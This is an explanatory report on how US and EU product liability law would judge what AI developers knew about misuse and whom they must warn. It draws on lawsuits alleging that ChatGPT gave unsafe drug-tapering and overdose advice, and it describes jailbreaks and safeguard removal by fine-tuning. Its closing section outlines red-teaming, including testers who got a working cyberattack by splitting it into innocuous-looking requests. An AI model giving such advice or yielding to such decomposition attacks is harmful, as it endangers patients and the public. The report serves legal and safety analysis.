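# What developers of general-purpose AI models can reasonably know about misuse, and whom they must warn

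## What does it mean for a developer to know about misuse?

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing computer code, translating and making images. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model's developer is the company that trains and releases it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Other businesses build these models into their own products, and people use those products for purposes the developer did not list in advance, some of them harmful. In this report, misuse means use that causes harm and that the developer did not intend, whether the user was malicious, careless or merely doing something outside the model's stated purpose.

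In the United States, a company may have to compensate a person injured by its product if it gave no adequate warning of a risk that it knew or should have known about. Courts developed this claim, called failure to warn, for products such as drugs and power tools, which have comparatively few uses. A general-purpose model has far more uses, and engineers cannot read its code to find out how it will answer a given question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such models learn from very large collections of examples instead of following rules that programmers write by hand. To find out what its model tells patients about a drug, a developer has to ask the model or review the answers it has already given them.

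### From the developer to the person harmed

There may be several parties between a developer and the person harmed, or none. A deployer is a business, institution or professional that uses a developer's model to serve others, such as a hospital or an app maker. The user is whoever types the question. The person harmed may be the user or someone who never used the software. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists seven kinds of actor, from suppliers of computing power to users, a group in which it includes medical patients. One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and runs a store for applications that other people build on them.

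Models reach people by three routes, and the developer keeps a different amount of control on each.

The shortest route from model to user is an app that the developer runs itself. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. OpenAI designs the whole system, and every message passes through computers that OpenAI operates or rents.

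Developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and receive an answer. That company, the deployer, designs what the user sees, writes standing instructions for the model and decides who may use the product. A shop's customer service chatbot often works this way. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

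The remaining route is open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Some developers publish them, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer cannot recall a model released this way, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and can run it where nobody monitors them.

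Deployers often change a model before they use it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's clinical notes. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. They conclude that developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every such change, and that deployers may know too little about the underlying model to spot them. Predicting an accident may require both the developer's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of the setting.

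Whom a developer can warn depends on how people reach its model, even when the model gives the same bad advice. Suppose a person with epilepsy wants to take less of an anti-seizure drug, and the model proposes a schedule that cuts the dose too quickly, so the seizures come back. If the patient asked in the developer's own app, the developer can reach the patient. If a doctor asked, perhaps in software that a hospital bought, and wrote the schedule into a prescription, the developer can reach the doctor, but the patient may not know that AI was involved. If the patient asked a medication-reminder app whose maker uses the model through an API, the developer can reach only that company, and the patient may never have heard of the developer. Drug makers may often satisfy their duty by warning the prescribing doctor, whom lawyers call a learned intermediary, but it is far from obvious who fills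 that role for an AI model.

A real lawsuit resembles the version with no intermediary. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle, filed in California state court on October 27, 2026. In their account, reported in WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), Wan had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for years. Facing the loss of a job, and worried that memory and speech problems would make it hard to find another, Wan asked ChatGPT for help reducing the dose. ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for stopping in about 25 days, later sped it up, and described the seizures that followed as part of recovery. Wan died in February 2026. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

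### Malicious use, use outside the stated purpose, and over-reliance

Criminal groups and attackers with links to governments already use general-purpose models in cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Warning malicious users is pointless because they already intend the harm. If a warning can help at all, it must go to the likely victims or the authorities.

Other users mean no harm but use the model for something its developer says it isn't meant for. The family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in 2026. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, they allege that the chatbot "assisted him to choose his next drug" and suggested amounts and combinations. In Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that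 ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the version Nelson used is no longer available. Nelson's use was outside ChatGPT's stated purpose, at least as OpenAI describes it.

People can rely too much on wrong output even when the developer welcomes the use. The doctor in the imaginary case asks a sensible question, gets a bad schedule and copies it out without checking it. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

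Whether over-reliance counts as misuse is debatable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes misleading advice as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. In the doctor's case, both the answer and the trust in it were mistaken. In a lawsuit, a developer's lawyers have reason to argue that the customer misused a tool that came with a disclaimer, and the injured person's lawyers have reason to argue that the tool was defective. Nelson's family claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence based on the same facts. The categories also overlap in practice. According to the parents, Wan was using a chatbot in place of something its maker says it cannot replace, and was also believing wrong answers.

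### Negligence and strict liability

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which an injured person can sue. Two kinds matter most here.

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. The injured person, the plaintiff, must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a primer for members of Congress, gives the example of a driver who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. It adds that duties vary with the defendant: drivers owe other people reasonable care, while doctors owe patients the stricter standard of their profession. In the dosing case, a patient suing the developer would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for bad dosing advice, blocked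 it, or warned about it, and that doing so would have prevented the seizures. Causation can be hard to prove, because the developer may argue that the patient would have ignored a warning or that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

Strict product liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. The plaintiff must show that the defendant was in the business of selling the product, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, notes that plaintiffs can generally bring such claims against anyone in the chain of commerce, even a seller who was unaware of the defect. The patient with the reminder app might therefore sue both the app's maker and the model's developer. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a product at all, rather than a service or a form of speech.

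Knowledge usually matters in failure-to-warn claims, even under strict liability, where care is irrelevant. Most American courts still ask whether the maker knew or could have known of the risk, since nobody can warn of a danger that could not have been discovered.

Scholars disagree about how well this body of law suits AI. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, discuss the judge Frank Easterbrook's argument, in a 1996 lecture, that the internet didn't need its own law any more than horses did, and that judges should apply ordinary rules to it. They doubt that this approach will work for generative AI, partly because the technology is general-purpose, but they don't recommend particular changes. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, compares negligence with alternative regimes and favors letting courts develop negligence law step by step.

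### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what the defendant knew. If a tester at the developer asked the model for a lamotrigine dosing schedule, got a dangerous one and wrote it up for colleagues, the company has actual knowledge that its model can do this. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the defendant as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. If nobody ran that test, but any careful company with millions of users asking about their medicines would have, a court can treat the developer as though it had seen the result. Without this rule, a company could escape liability by not investigating.

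Plaintiffs tend to allege both kinds of knowledge. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit in which the plaintiffs say OpenAI had "actual and constructive knowledge" that ChatGPT's humanlike design hid its limitations and encouraged people to turn to it in place of other people. Alleging constructive knowledge lets the plaintiffs argue that the company should have known, even if its internal documents turn out to contain nothing damaging.

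Constructive knowledge depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, even if they could not have predicted the exact chain of events. No developer could have foreseen that a particular engineer in Seattle would stop taking a particular drug, but it is much easier to foresee that some people would change their medication on a chatbot's advice.

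### Possibility, rate and the particular user

"The developer knew about the misuse" can mean at least three things, and arguments about AI liability often slide from one to another.

Knowing about misuse can mean knowing that a particular kind of misuse is possible. One successful attempt in testing is enough to establish that. But a model that will answer almost any question can be misused in an enormous number of ways, so a developer that knows only what is possible has little idea which of them matter.

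Knowing about misuse can mean knowing that it happens at some rate. The Tech Justice Law Project, which speaks for the plaintiffs in the Nelson case, alleges something close to this when it says OpenAI released its product "with knowledge that it was being used as a de facto medical triage system". Even a low rate of misuse can affect many people when a product is widely used. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer handles 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 includes a request for help in cutting down a prescribed drug. That makes 1,000 requests a day. If the model answers one in twenty of them dangerously, there are 50 dangerous answers, and if one user in ten follows the advice, five people a day are at risk. A developer can estimate the number of requests from its records and the share of dangerous answers from testing. It is much harder to estimate how many users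 follow the advice, because they do so outside the conversation.

Knowing about misuse can also mean knowing that a particular user was doing it. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, and Fortune (2025), drawing on the case, reported that the company's own systems had flagged 377 of Raine's messages as self-harm content. Software applied those flags, so they do not establish that any employee had read the messages. The family can argue that a company knows what its systems record, while the company can argue that it does not know about a flag nobody has read. Even if a court agreed with the company about actual knowledge, the question of constructive knowledge would remain, which is whether a reasonable company that built a system to flag such messages would also check the flags. Wan's case raises the same difficulty, although the press accounts mention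 no flags. WPXI, citing The New York Times, reported that chat logs showed at least 158 occasions on which Wan raised concerns about tapering off the drug, and that the chatbot only occasionally answered that Wan should talk to doctors.

How much of this a developer can learn depends heavily on the route by which the model reached the user.

| Route | Is the misuse possible? | How often does it happen? | Who is doing it? |
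|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Testing can show it | The developer can estimate it from conversations | The developer can see the account, though not always the person behind it |
| Access through an API | Testing can show it for the model, less surely for the deployer's finished product | The developer can estimate it in part, where it keeps and reviews the traffic | The developer usually sees the deployer's account; the deployer may know the user |
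| Open weights | Testing can show it before release, but others may alter the model afterwards | The developer depends on outside reports and research | The developer cannot see |

The three kinds of knowledge also call for different responses. A developer that knows its model can produce a dangerous tapering schedule can retrain it, or tell all users and deployers not to rely on it for doses. If the developer has evidence that thousands of people ask for such schedules every week, it has reason to prioritize that warning over others. If it knows that one user has been reducing their dose of a seizure drug for three weeks and is reporting seizures, a general notice seems inadequate, because the developer could interrupt that conversation and tell the user to call a doctor.

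## How does product law decide what a manufacturer should have known?

Most American law on what a manufacturer should have known comes from cases about asbestos, medicines and household goods. A judge who accepts that an AI model is a product will probably begin with those cases when hearing a claim against its developer. If the judge does not accept that, the injured person can still sue for negligence, where the court asks much the same question about what a reasonable company would have found out.

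### The test for a missing warning

Many judges start from a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it. The institute approved the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* in May 1997, and *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) sets out its rules with comments. Some states still follow section 402A of the older *Restatement (Second)*, and several of the cases below apply that section.

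Section 2(c) of the newer Restatement covers warnings. Under it, a product is defective if the seller could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm by giving reasonable instructions or warnings, and if their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. Take the patient with epilepsy whose chatbot proposed cutting an anti-seizure drug too quickly. To win under this section, the patient would have to get past five points:

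1. The risk was foreseeable when the developer released the model. A seller counts as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have shown, so it is no answer that nobody at the company ran the test.
2. A reasonable warning could have reduced the risk. The developer could have told users that stopping such a drug quickly can bring the seizures back, and that the model sometimes proposes unsafe schedules.
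3. Without the warning, the model was not reasonably safe. Courts look at the seriousness of the harm, at who the users are, and at whether those users would notice and understand the message. A general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen may be too weak.
4. The danger was not obvious or generally known.
5. An adequate warning would have prevented the injury.

A warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains that a maker that can foresee a harmful use must first design the product to remove or minimize the risk, then warn of whatever risk remains. If a developer could cheaply train its model to stop writing tapering schedules, a disclaimer would not be enough.

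### An expert's knowledge and the duty to test

The leading case on what a manufacturer must find out is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), which concerned asbestos. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. Doctors later found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and Borel died before the trial. The jury put the damages at $79,436. The manufacturers appealed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict.

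The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. But one expert counted dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects from before 1935, and the manufacturers' own expert agreed that the link to asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field. It must keep up with the science and is presumed to know what the science has established.

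A manufacturer must also test its product in proportion to the danger. None of the defendants had ever tested how their insulation affected the workers who installed it, or checked whether those workers breathed more dust than the limits industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. The court said that a company may not simply wait for others to "sound the hue and cry". Constructive knowledge therefore includes both what a company would have read and what it would have discovered for itself.

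The manufacturers could point to one reassuring study, a 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards that found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of those workers had done the job for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years or more to show, so the survey was weak evidence of safety. A study published in 1965 examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and abnormalities in over 90 percent of those with more than forty years in the trade. A developer that checks only a model's first answer about lamotrigine could likewise miss a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, as Bowen Wan's parents allege happened with ChatGPT.

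A manufacturer may have to warn of a harm even when it is rare. The Fifth Circuit relied on *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, in which a company had sold polio vaccine without disclosing that about one person in a million would catch polio from it. The company argued that so small a risk was not unreasonable. The *Davis* court rejected this purely statistical approach and said that the seller must disclose the risk when the possible harm is death or major disability and the person has a real choice to make.

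Rates also depend on which people are counted. In the previous section's invented example, one conversation in two million produced a dangerous answer, but the rate was one in twenty among people who asked for help cutting down on a drug. A developer's lawyers will prefer to cite the first rate, but a patient would want to know the second before asking.

### Risks that nobody could have discovered

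*Borel* required manufacturers to warn only of dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that limit in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Six groups of workers and their survivors had sued asbestos companies, which raised a "state-of-the-art" defense, arguing that, given the science of the time, nobody could have known that insulation products were dangerous at the concentrations found in places like shipyards. The court struck out the defense even though it assumed this was true.

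The court gave three practical reasons. Companies can insure against injuries and include the cost in their prices, so that those who profit from a product or use it pay for the harm it does. Liability for undiscovered hazards also gives industry a reason to look for them, because the state of the art depends partly on how much companies spend on safety research. Finally, a trial about what scientists could have known in a given year would be slow, expensive and confusing, with experts in the history of science speculating on both sides.

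This last reason applies with some force to AI. Outside researchers study models, but developers decide how much testing to pay for before release, and a jury would have to imagine what better-funded testing would have revealed. A separate dispute is whether liability for what a company should have known encourages research or leads companies to avoid it.

The New Jersey Supreme Court abandoned *Beshada* as a general rule two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned gray after she took an antibiotic, Declomycin, as a small child. Her father, a doctor, had prescribed it from 1960 until the end of 1963. Its maker, Lederle Laboratories, said that it had not known of the side effect in time. The court returned to the ordinary test, under which a maker is liable for dangers it knew of or should have known of, and observed that a warning about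 an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". It confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that asbestos companies still could not use the defense that a danger was unknowable.

Even so, the Supreme Court ordered a new trial after the jury had found for Lederle, because the evidence was overwhelming that the company knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and kept selling Declomycin without a warning. In November 1962, Lederle had written to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposing a warning about tooth discoloration for all its drugs of this type. The FDA answered that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular. Eight doctors complained about the drug in 1963, but the warning did not appear until that December.

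The opinion's standard for what a company should have known also fits AI developers unusually well. A maker is treated as knowing any reliable information it could reasonably have obtained, including complaints from ordinary consumers as well as published science. In fields that affect public health, the court added, a maker may have to seek out information about how the public uses its product. Lederle depended largely on journals and on doctors who chose to write to it. A developer that runs its own app already has its users' conversations, subject to its privacy promises to them. It would struggle to argue that it could not have obtained evidence of people asking about their medicines.

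*Feldman* also shifted the burden of proof in New Jersey strict liability cases about warnings. Manufacturers must prove that the information was not reasonably available, because they are the experts and often do the testing themselves. This matters a great deal when the defendant holds the test results.

In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed asbestos manufacturers to present evidence that nobody could have known of the risk. Carl Anderson, an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, claimed that he got lung disease from asbestos that others were installing and removing nearby. The court reasoned that if manufacturers could not present such evidence, they would become insurers of everyone who used their products.

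The court maintained that strict liability differs from negligence. Suppose a developer's own tests find that its model gives safe advice on tapering, but respected outside researchers have shown that it does not. In a negligence case, the developer might persuade a jury that it reasonably trusted its own results. In a strict liability case in California, that argument would not help if the danger was known, or knowable, in light of the best scientific knowledge generally recognized at the time. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the difference often mattered little in practice, because the plaintiff loses under either theory if the risk was unknowable.

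Very little about a model's answers is unknowable in the sense these courts meant, because a developer can ask its model about lamotrigine before release. But it cannot ask about everything, so the parties would likely argue about whether a careful company would have run that particular test. Under *Borel*, a manufacturer must test in proportion to the danger. That seems to require testing questions about common prescription drugs. It is less clear that it requires testing questions that combine a rare hobby with a rare illness.

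### Dangers that come to light after the sale

In *Feldman* the court said that a company that acquires actual or constructive knowledge of a danger after people already have its product may have to take reasonable steps to notify them. If Dr. Feldman had a supply of Declomycin at home when Lederle learned of the staining, the company would have had to tell, at a minimum, the doctors it had directly encouraged to use the drug.

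Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* turns this duty into a test. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller in its position would do so, which is the case when:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- the seller can get the warning to them, and they can act on it;
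- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Under the comments to section 10, most sellers need not monitor their products in use, because doing so would usually be too burdensome. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, however, have a continuing duty to watch for new risks, and any seller with reason to suspect a serious hidden danger may have to investigate.

A developer that runs its own app easily meets the second and third conditions, since it can put a message on every user's screen within hours. A developer that sells access to other companies can reach those companies. One that publishes a model's weights can post a notice, but it has no list of who downloaded them.

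The time of "sale" is also unclear for a hosted model. A power saw leaves the factory once, but a chatbot's developer supplies a new answer each time someone types a question. If the developer learned of dangerous tapering schedules in March, a patient who received one in April could argue that the developer knew of the danger before supplying it. On that view, the patient would not need a special post-sale rule.

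### Foreseeable misuse

Manufacturers used to have a stronger defense when a customer misused a product. According to In Compliance Magazine, section 402A imposed no liability for injuries from "mishandling" or "excessive use". Courts today mostly look at whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025) limits a supplier's duty to uses it could reasonably have foreseen, and frees it from liability if an unforeseeable misuse caused the injury. A disclaimer that "this product is not for medical advice" therefore doesn't by itself rule out liability, because it may be foreseeable that people will ignore it.

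In *Moran v. Faberge, Inc*, as summarized by Quimbee, 15-year-old Randy Williams poured Fabergé cologne below the flame of a lit candle. The cologne flared up and burned a friend, Nancy Moran. The bottle had no flammability warning, although Fabergé acknowledged knowing that cologne was dangerous near a flame. A jury found for Moran, but the trial judge overrode the verdict.

Moran lost the first appeal, *Moran v. Williams* (1974), in which the Maryland Court of Special Appeals asked whether Fabergé should have foreseen that two teenagers would try to scent a burning candle by pouring cologne on it. In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), the state's highest court, the Maryland Court of Appeals, asked a broader question. It held that a jury could decide whether Fabergé should have foreseen that somebody at home might bring the cologne near a flame, and it reinstated the verdict. Judge O'Donnell, dissenting,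 stressed that a supplier's liability covers use in the manner for which it supplies the product.

In a later opinion, the Maryland Court of Appeals pointed to another reason for the decision. Printing a few words on a bottle costs almost nothing, so even a modest risk can justify a warning. This reasoning applies to chatbots only up to a point, because a thousand warnings would make the few that matter hard to notice, however little each one costs to add.

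Carelessness alone doesn't count as misuse either. LexPlug's case summary *Ellsworth v. Sherne Lingerie, Inc* describes a claim about a nightgown that caught fire near a stove. The court thought it foreseeable that somebody would wear a nightgown in the kitchen, might wear it inside out, and might be briefly inattentive. Trusting a chatbot's confident answer without checking it looks like a similar lapse, particularly when the developer has designed the chatbot to be helpful and easy to talk to. These cases are less helpful on deliberate crime, since Williams meant no harm with the candle and a label could have prevented the accident.

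### When a customer removes the safeguard

In *Liriano v. Hobart*, a 17-year-old employee at a New York grocery lost a hand and part of an arm in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but somebody at the store had removed it, and the machine carried no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart had learned that many buyers were removing the guards, and it put warnings on later machines.

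New York does not let a plaintiff blame a machine's design if the machine was safe when sold and the customer substantially altered it. In 1998, however, the state's highest court held that the plaintiff could still sue for failure to warn. The following year, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the plaintiff in that case, a worker injured by a grinder. It reasoned that a person who can see that a grinder is dangerous may still not know that a guard for it exists. A warning could have told the worker to ask for one.

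The nearest AI equivalent is a deployer that weakens a model's safeguards and then offers the model to people who don't know it has done so. Suppose the maker of the medication-reminder app fine-tunes a model to answer more of its customers' questions, and the model stops refusing to write tapering schedules. The patient is in the grocery worker's position if they don't know that the original model would have refused. The developer is in Hobart's position if it has reason to know that fine-tuning can have this effect. Williams and colleagues cite published research showing that it can.

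But Hobart could attach a label to the grinder, where the next worker would see it. A model developer can put a warning in the technical documents it gives the app maker, but the app maker alone decides what appears on the patient's screen. So *Liriano* supports a duty to warn the app maker that fine-tuning may remove safeguards, and only weakly supports a duty to warn the patient directly.

The analogy is weaker when users remove the safeguards themselves, for example with a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. In *Liriano*, the New York court accepted that a person who helped to remove a guard, and understood what it was for, may be unable to show that a warning would have made any difference. For a user who spends an evening getting around refusals about explosives, the refusals are themselves a warning. This is less clearly true for someone who rephrases a question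 once and gets an answer, because they may not realize there was a safeguard.

A stranger hurt by a jailbroken model would not have seen a warning, so their better argument is that the model's design made the safeguard too easy to remove. New York's rule on alterations could block that argument if the court regards the jailbreak as a substantial change to a product that was safe when it left the developer.

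Courts have sometimes gone further and required a maker to warn about things that other companies add to its product. In *May v. Air & Liquid Systems Corp* (2015), the Maryland Court of Appeals held that manufacturers can have a duty to warn about asbestos parts they did not supply, but only "under narrow circumstances". A developer whose model runs inside thousands of other products would argue that its situation falls outside those circumstances.

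### Obvious dangers and warnings that would have gone unheeded

Sellers need not warn people of a danger they already know about, but vague unease about a product is different from understanding what it can do. The asbestos companies argued that Borel knew of the danger, and he admitted having known for years that the dust was bad for him. But he and his fellow workers believed that it dissolved when it reached the lungs, and he did not learn that it could cause serious illness until doctors diagnosed him in 1969. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat the danger as obvious.

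Everybody probably knows by now that chatbots make mistakes, as developers will say, but that knowledge is vague. A person may know that chatbots sometimes get dates wrong and still not know that stopping lamotrigine in 25 days is dangerous, or that a chatbot might describe the resulting seizures as part of recovery.

The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed what happened. Borel said in a deposition before his death, "If I had known I would have gotten out of it." The Fifth Circuit held that the jury's verdict necessarily included a finding that Borel would have avoided the danger. Many courts presume that people follow adequate warnings and require the defendant to prove otherwise.

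In chatbot cases, the defendant may have unusually good evidence because the conversations are on record. OpenAI could argue that Wan saw ChatGPT's occasional advice to talk to doctors and carried on anyway. The family could reply that a few such remarks, among months of encouragement, were not an adequate warning and do not show how Wan would have responded to a clear warning.

### How general must the foreseen harm be?

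In *Moran*, two courts reached opposite results about the same teenager's burns, largely because one asked whether scenting a candle was foreseeable and the other asked whether exposure to a flame was. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the same dispute over AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Abungu imagines a hospital whose scheduling agent puts a heart patient too far down the list for surgery, and the patient dies as a result. The family will say it was obvious that a scheduling system might misjudge urgency. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted how its planning software would interact with this hospital's data.

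Foreseeability can matter at several stages of a negligence case. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. The jury decides whether the defendant breached that duty and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury (proximate cause). Surveys by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which Abungu draws on, found that most state courts consider foreseeability when deciding on duty, and that most of these look at the particular injury or risk. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it at that stage. In states that still do, a judge who defines the harm very specifically can end the case before a jury hears it.

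Abungu proposes that judges define foreseeable harm in broad categories. They would include any personal injury that results from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or "misalignment" (behavior that conflicts with what people intended), and leave the details to the jury. Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu discusses, takes a similar view of proximate cause. He would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted refinements. On Abungu's reading, Herbosch would also allow liability wherever a reasonable developer could have foreseen the category of harm.

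Other scholars doubt that the existing test can work. Yavar Bathaee asks how a "reasonable person" could foresee what a model will do when the people who built it cannot. Abungu answers that developers caused this unpredictability by choosing designs that perform well but are hard to interpret, and that they should not benefit from that choice in court. The fairness argument is persuasive, but Abungu's suggestion that developers could use more transparent methods, such as decision trees, is less so. Decision trees sort cases through a series of simple questions and cannot hold a conversation. For general-purpose models, the practical choice is whether to release an opaque model at all, and for which uses.

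One objection to broad categories is that they could make every harm foreseeable, because every developer knows that somebody will misuse its model and hurt someone. If that knowledge were enough, the developer would become the kind of insurer that the California court in *Anderson* refused to create. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that this would burden people unreasonably, and that it would produce little extra care because nobody can take precautions against what they can't foresee.

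Abungu replies that the proposal only moves the question to a later stage, where a developer can still persuade the jury that the injury was too strange to predict. That is a fair answer, but it is less reassuring to a company that must pay for a full trial to make the argument.

Abungu writes about negligence, and says that foreseeability does not play the same structural role in product claims for failure to warn. The objection has a more natural answer in those claims, because a warning has to be informative. The *Anderson* court worried that companies would escape liability with warnings so broad as to be "practically useless". A warning should therefore be specific enough to help a person act differently. "Keep away from flame" covers candles, stoves and cigarettes, and a manufacturer can print it without having thought of scented candles. "AI can make mistakes" is so broad that it gives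 the user almost no information. "Do not change your dose of a seizure drug on this chatbot's advice" would have covered Wan's case, along with those of many patients whose circumstances no tester imagined.

On this approach, a developer has a duty to warn if it knows that people ask the model how to come off their medicines, but not if it knows only that "someone will misuse it", because no useful warning follows from that. Courts have not adopted this as a rule for AI, and it would still leave hard cases, such as a danger that only a very long list of warnings could cover.

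### The new European rules

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although a later update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new ones.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. Developers therefore can't argue, as they still can in the United States, that a chatbot is only a service. The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a small model would probably qualify, but a large company that releases open weights to win customers for its other services might not.

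An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the maker knew of the risk or was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take its reasonably foreseeable use into account. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behavior of children. The preamble adds that a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe.

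Under EU law, a manufacturer has a defense if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts apply this test using the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. The rule is close to the one in *Feldman*, where the manufacturer also bore the burden of proof. EU countries may withhold the defense in some circumstances.

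The new directive differs most from American law in the period over which defects and knowledge can count against a maker. A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but the directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. A maker that can still supply updates counts as having control. The defense for undiscoverable defects also depends on control, so the relevant knowledge includes what becomes discoverable while the maker still has it. That period may last as long as the service does for a chatbot that its developer hosts and regularly updates, while for a downloaded model it may depend on whether the developer can still supply updates to the copy that caused the harm.

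## What can testing before release show?

*Borel* requires a manufacturer to test in proportion to the danger, so a court deciding what a developer should have known will consider what tests could have revealed. Before release, a developer can ask experts to try to misuse its model, use other software to attack it, measure how well it performs dangerous tasks, and study whether it helps untrained people do harm.

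Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. A detailed example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. The two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic released successors to both on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

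### Red-teaming by experts and by software

Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output, so that the developer can find a weakness before somebody exploits it. Experts help because they can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. Anthropic had specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defense develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then score how much it had helped. A score of 0 meant nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, and 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, the scores show that the model can help somebody, but not how many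 people it would help.

In automated red-teaming, one model attacks another. In one of Anthropic's tests, the attacker can call the target up to 400 times. It receives feedback when a safeguard blocks it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Software can make far more attempts than a person, although somebody still has to choose the goals.

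Outside companies also tested Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on its cyber safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests. The testers never got a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the job into requests that each looked legitimate and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. Even so, a developer that tests its model only in isolation may underestimate what an attacker can do by combining several models.

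### Dangerous capabilities and help for novices

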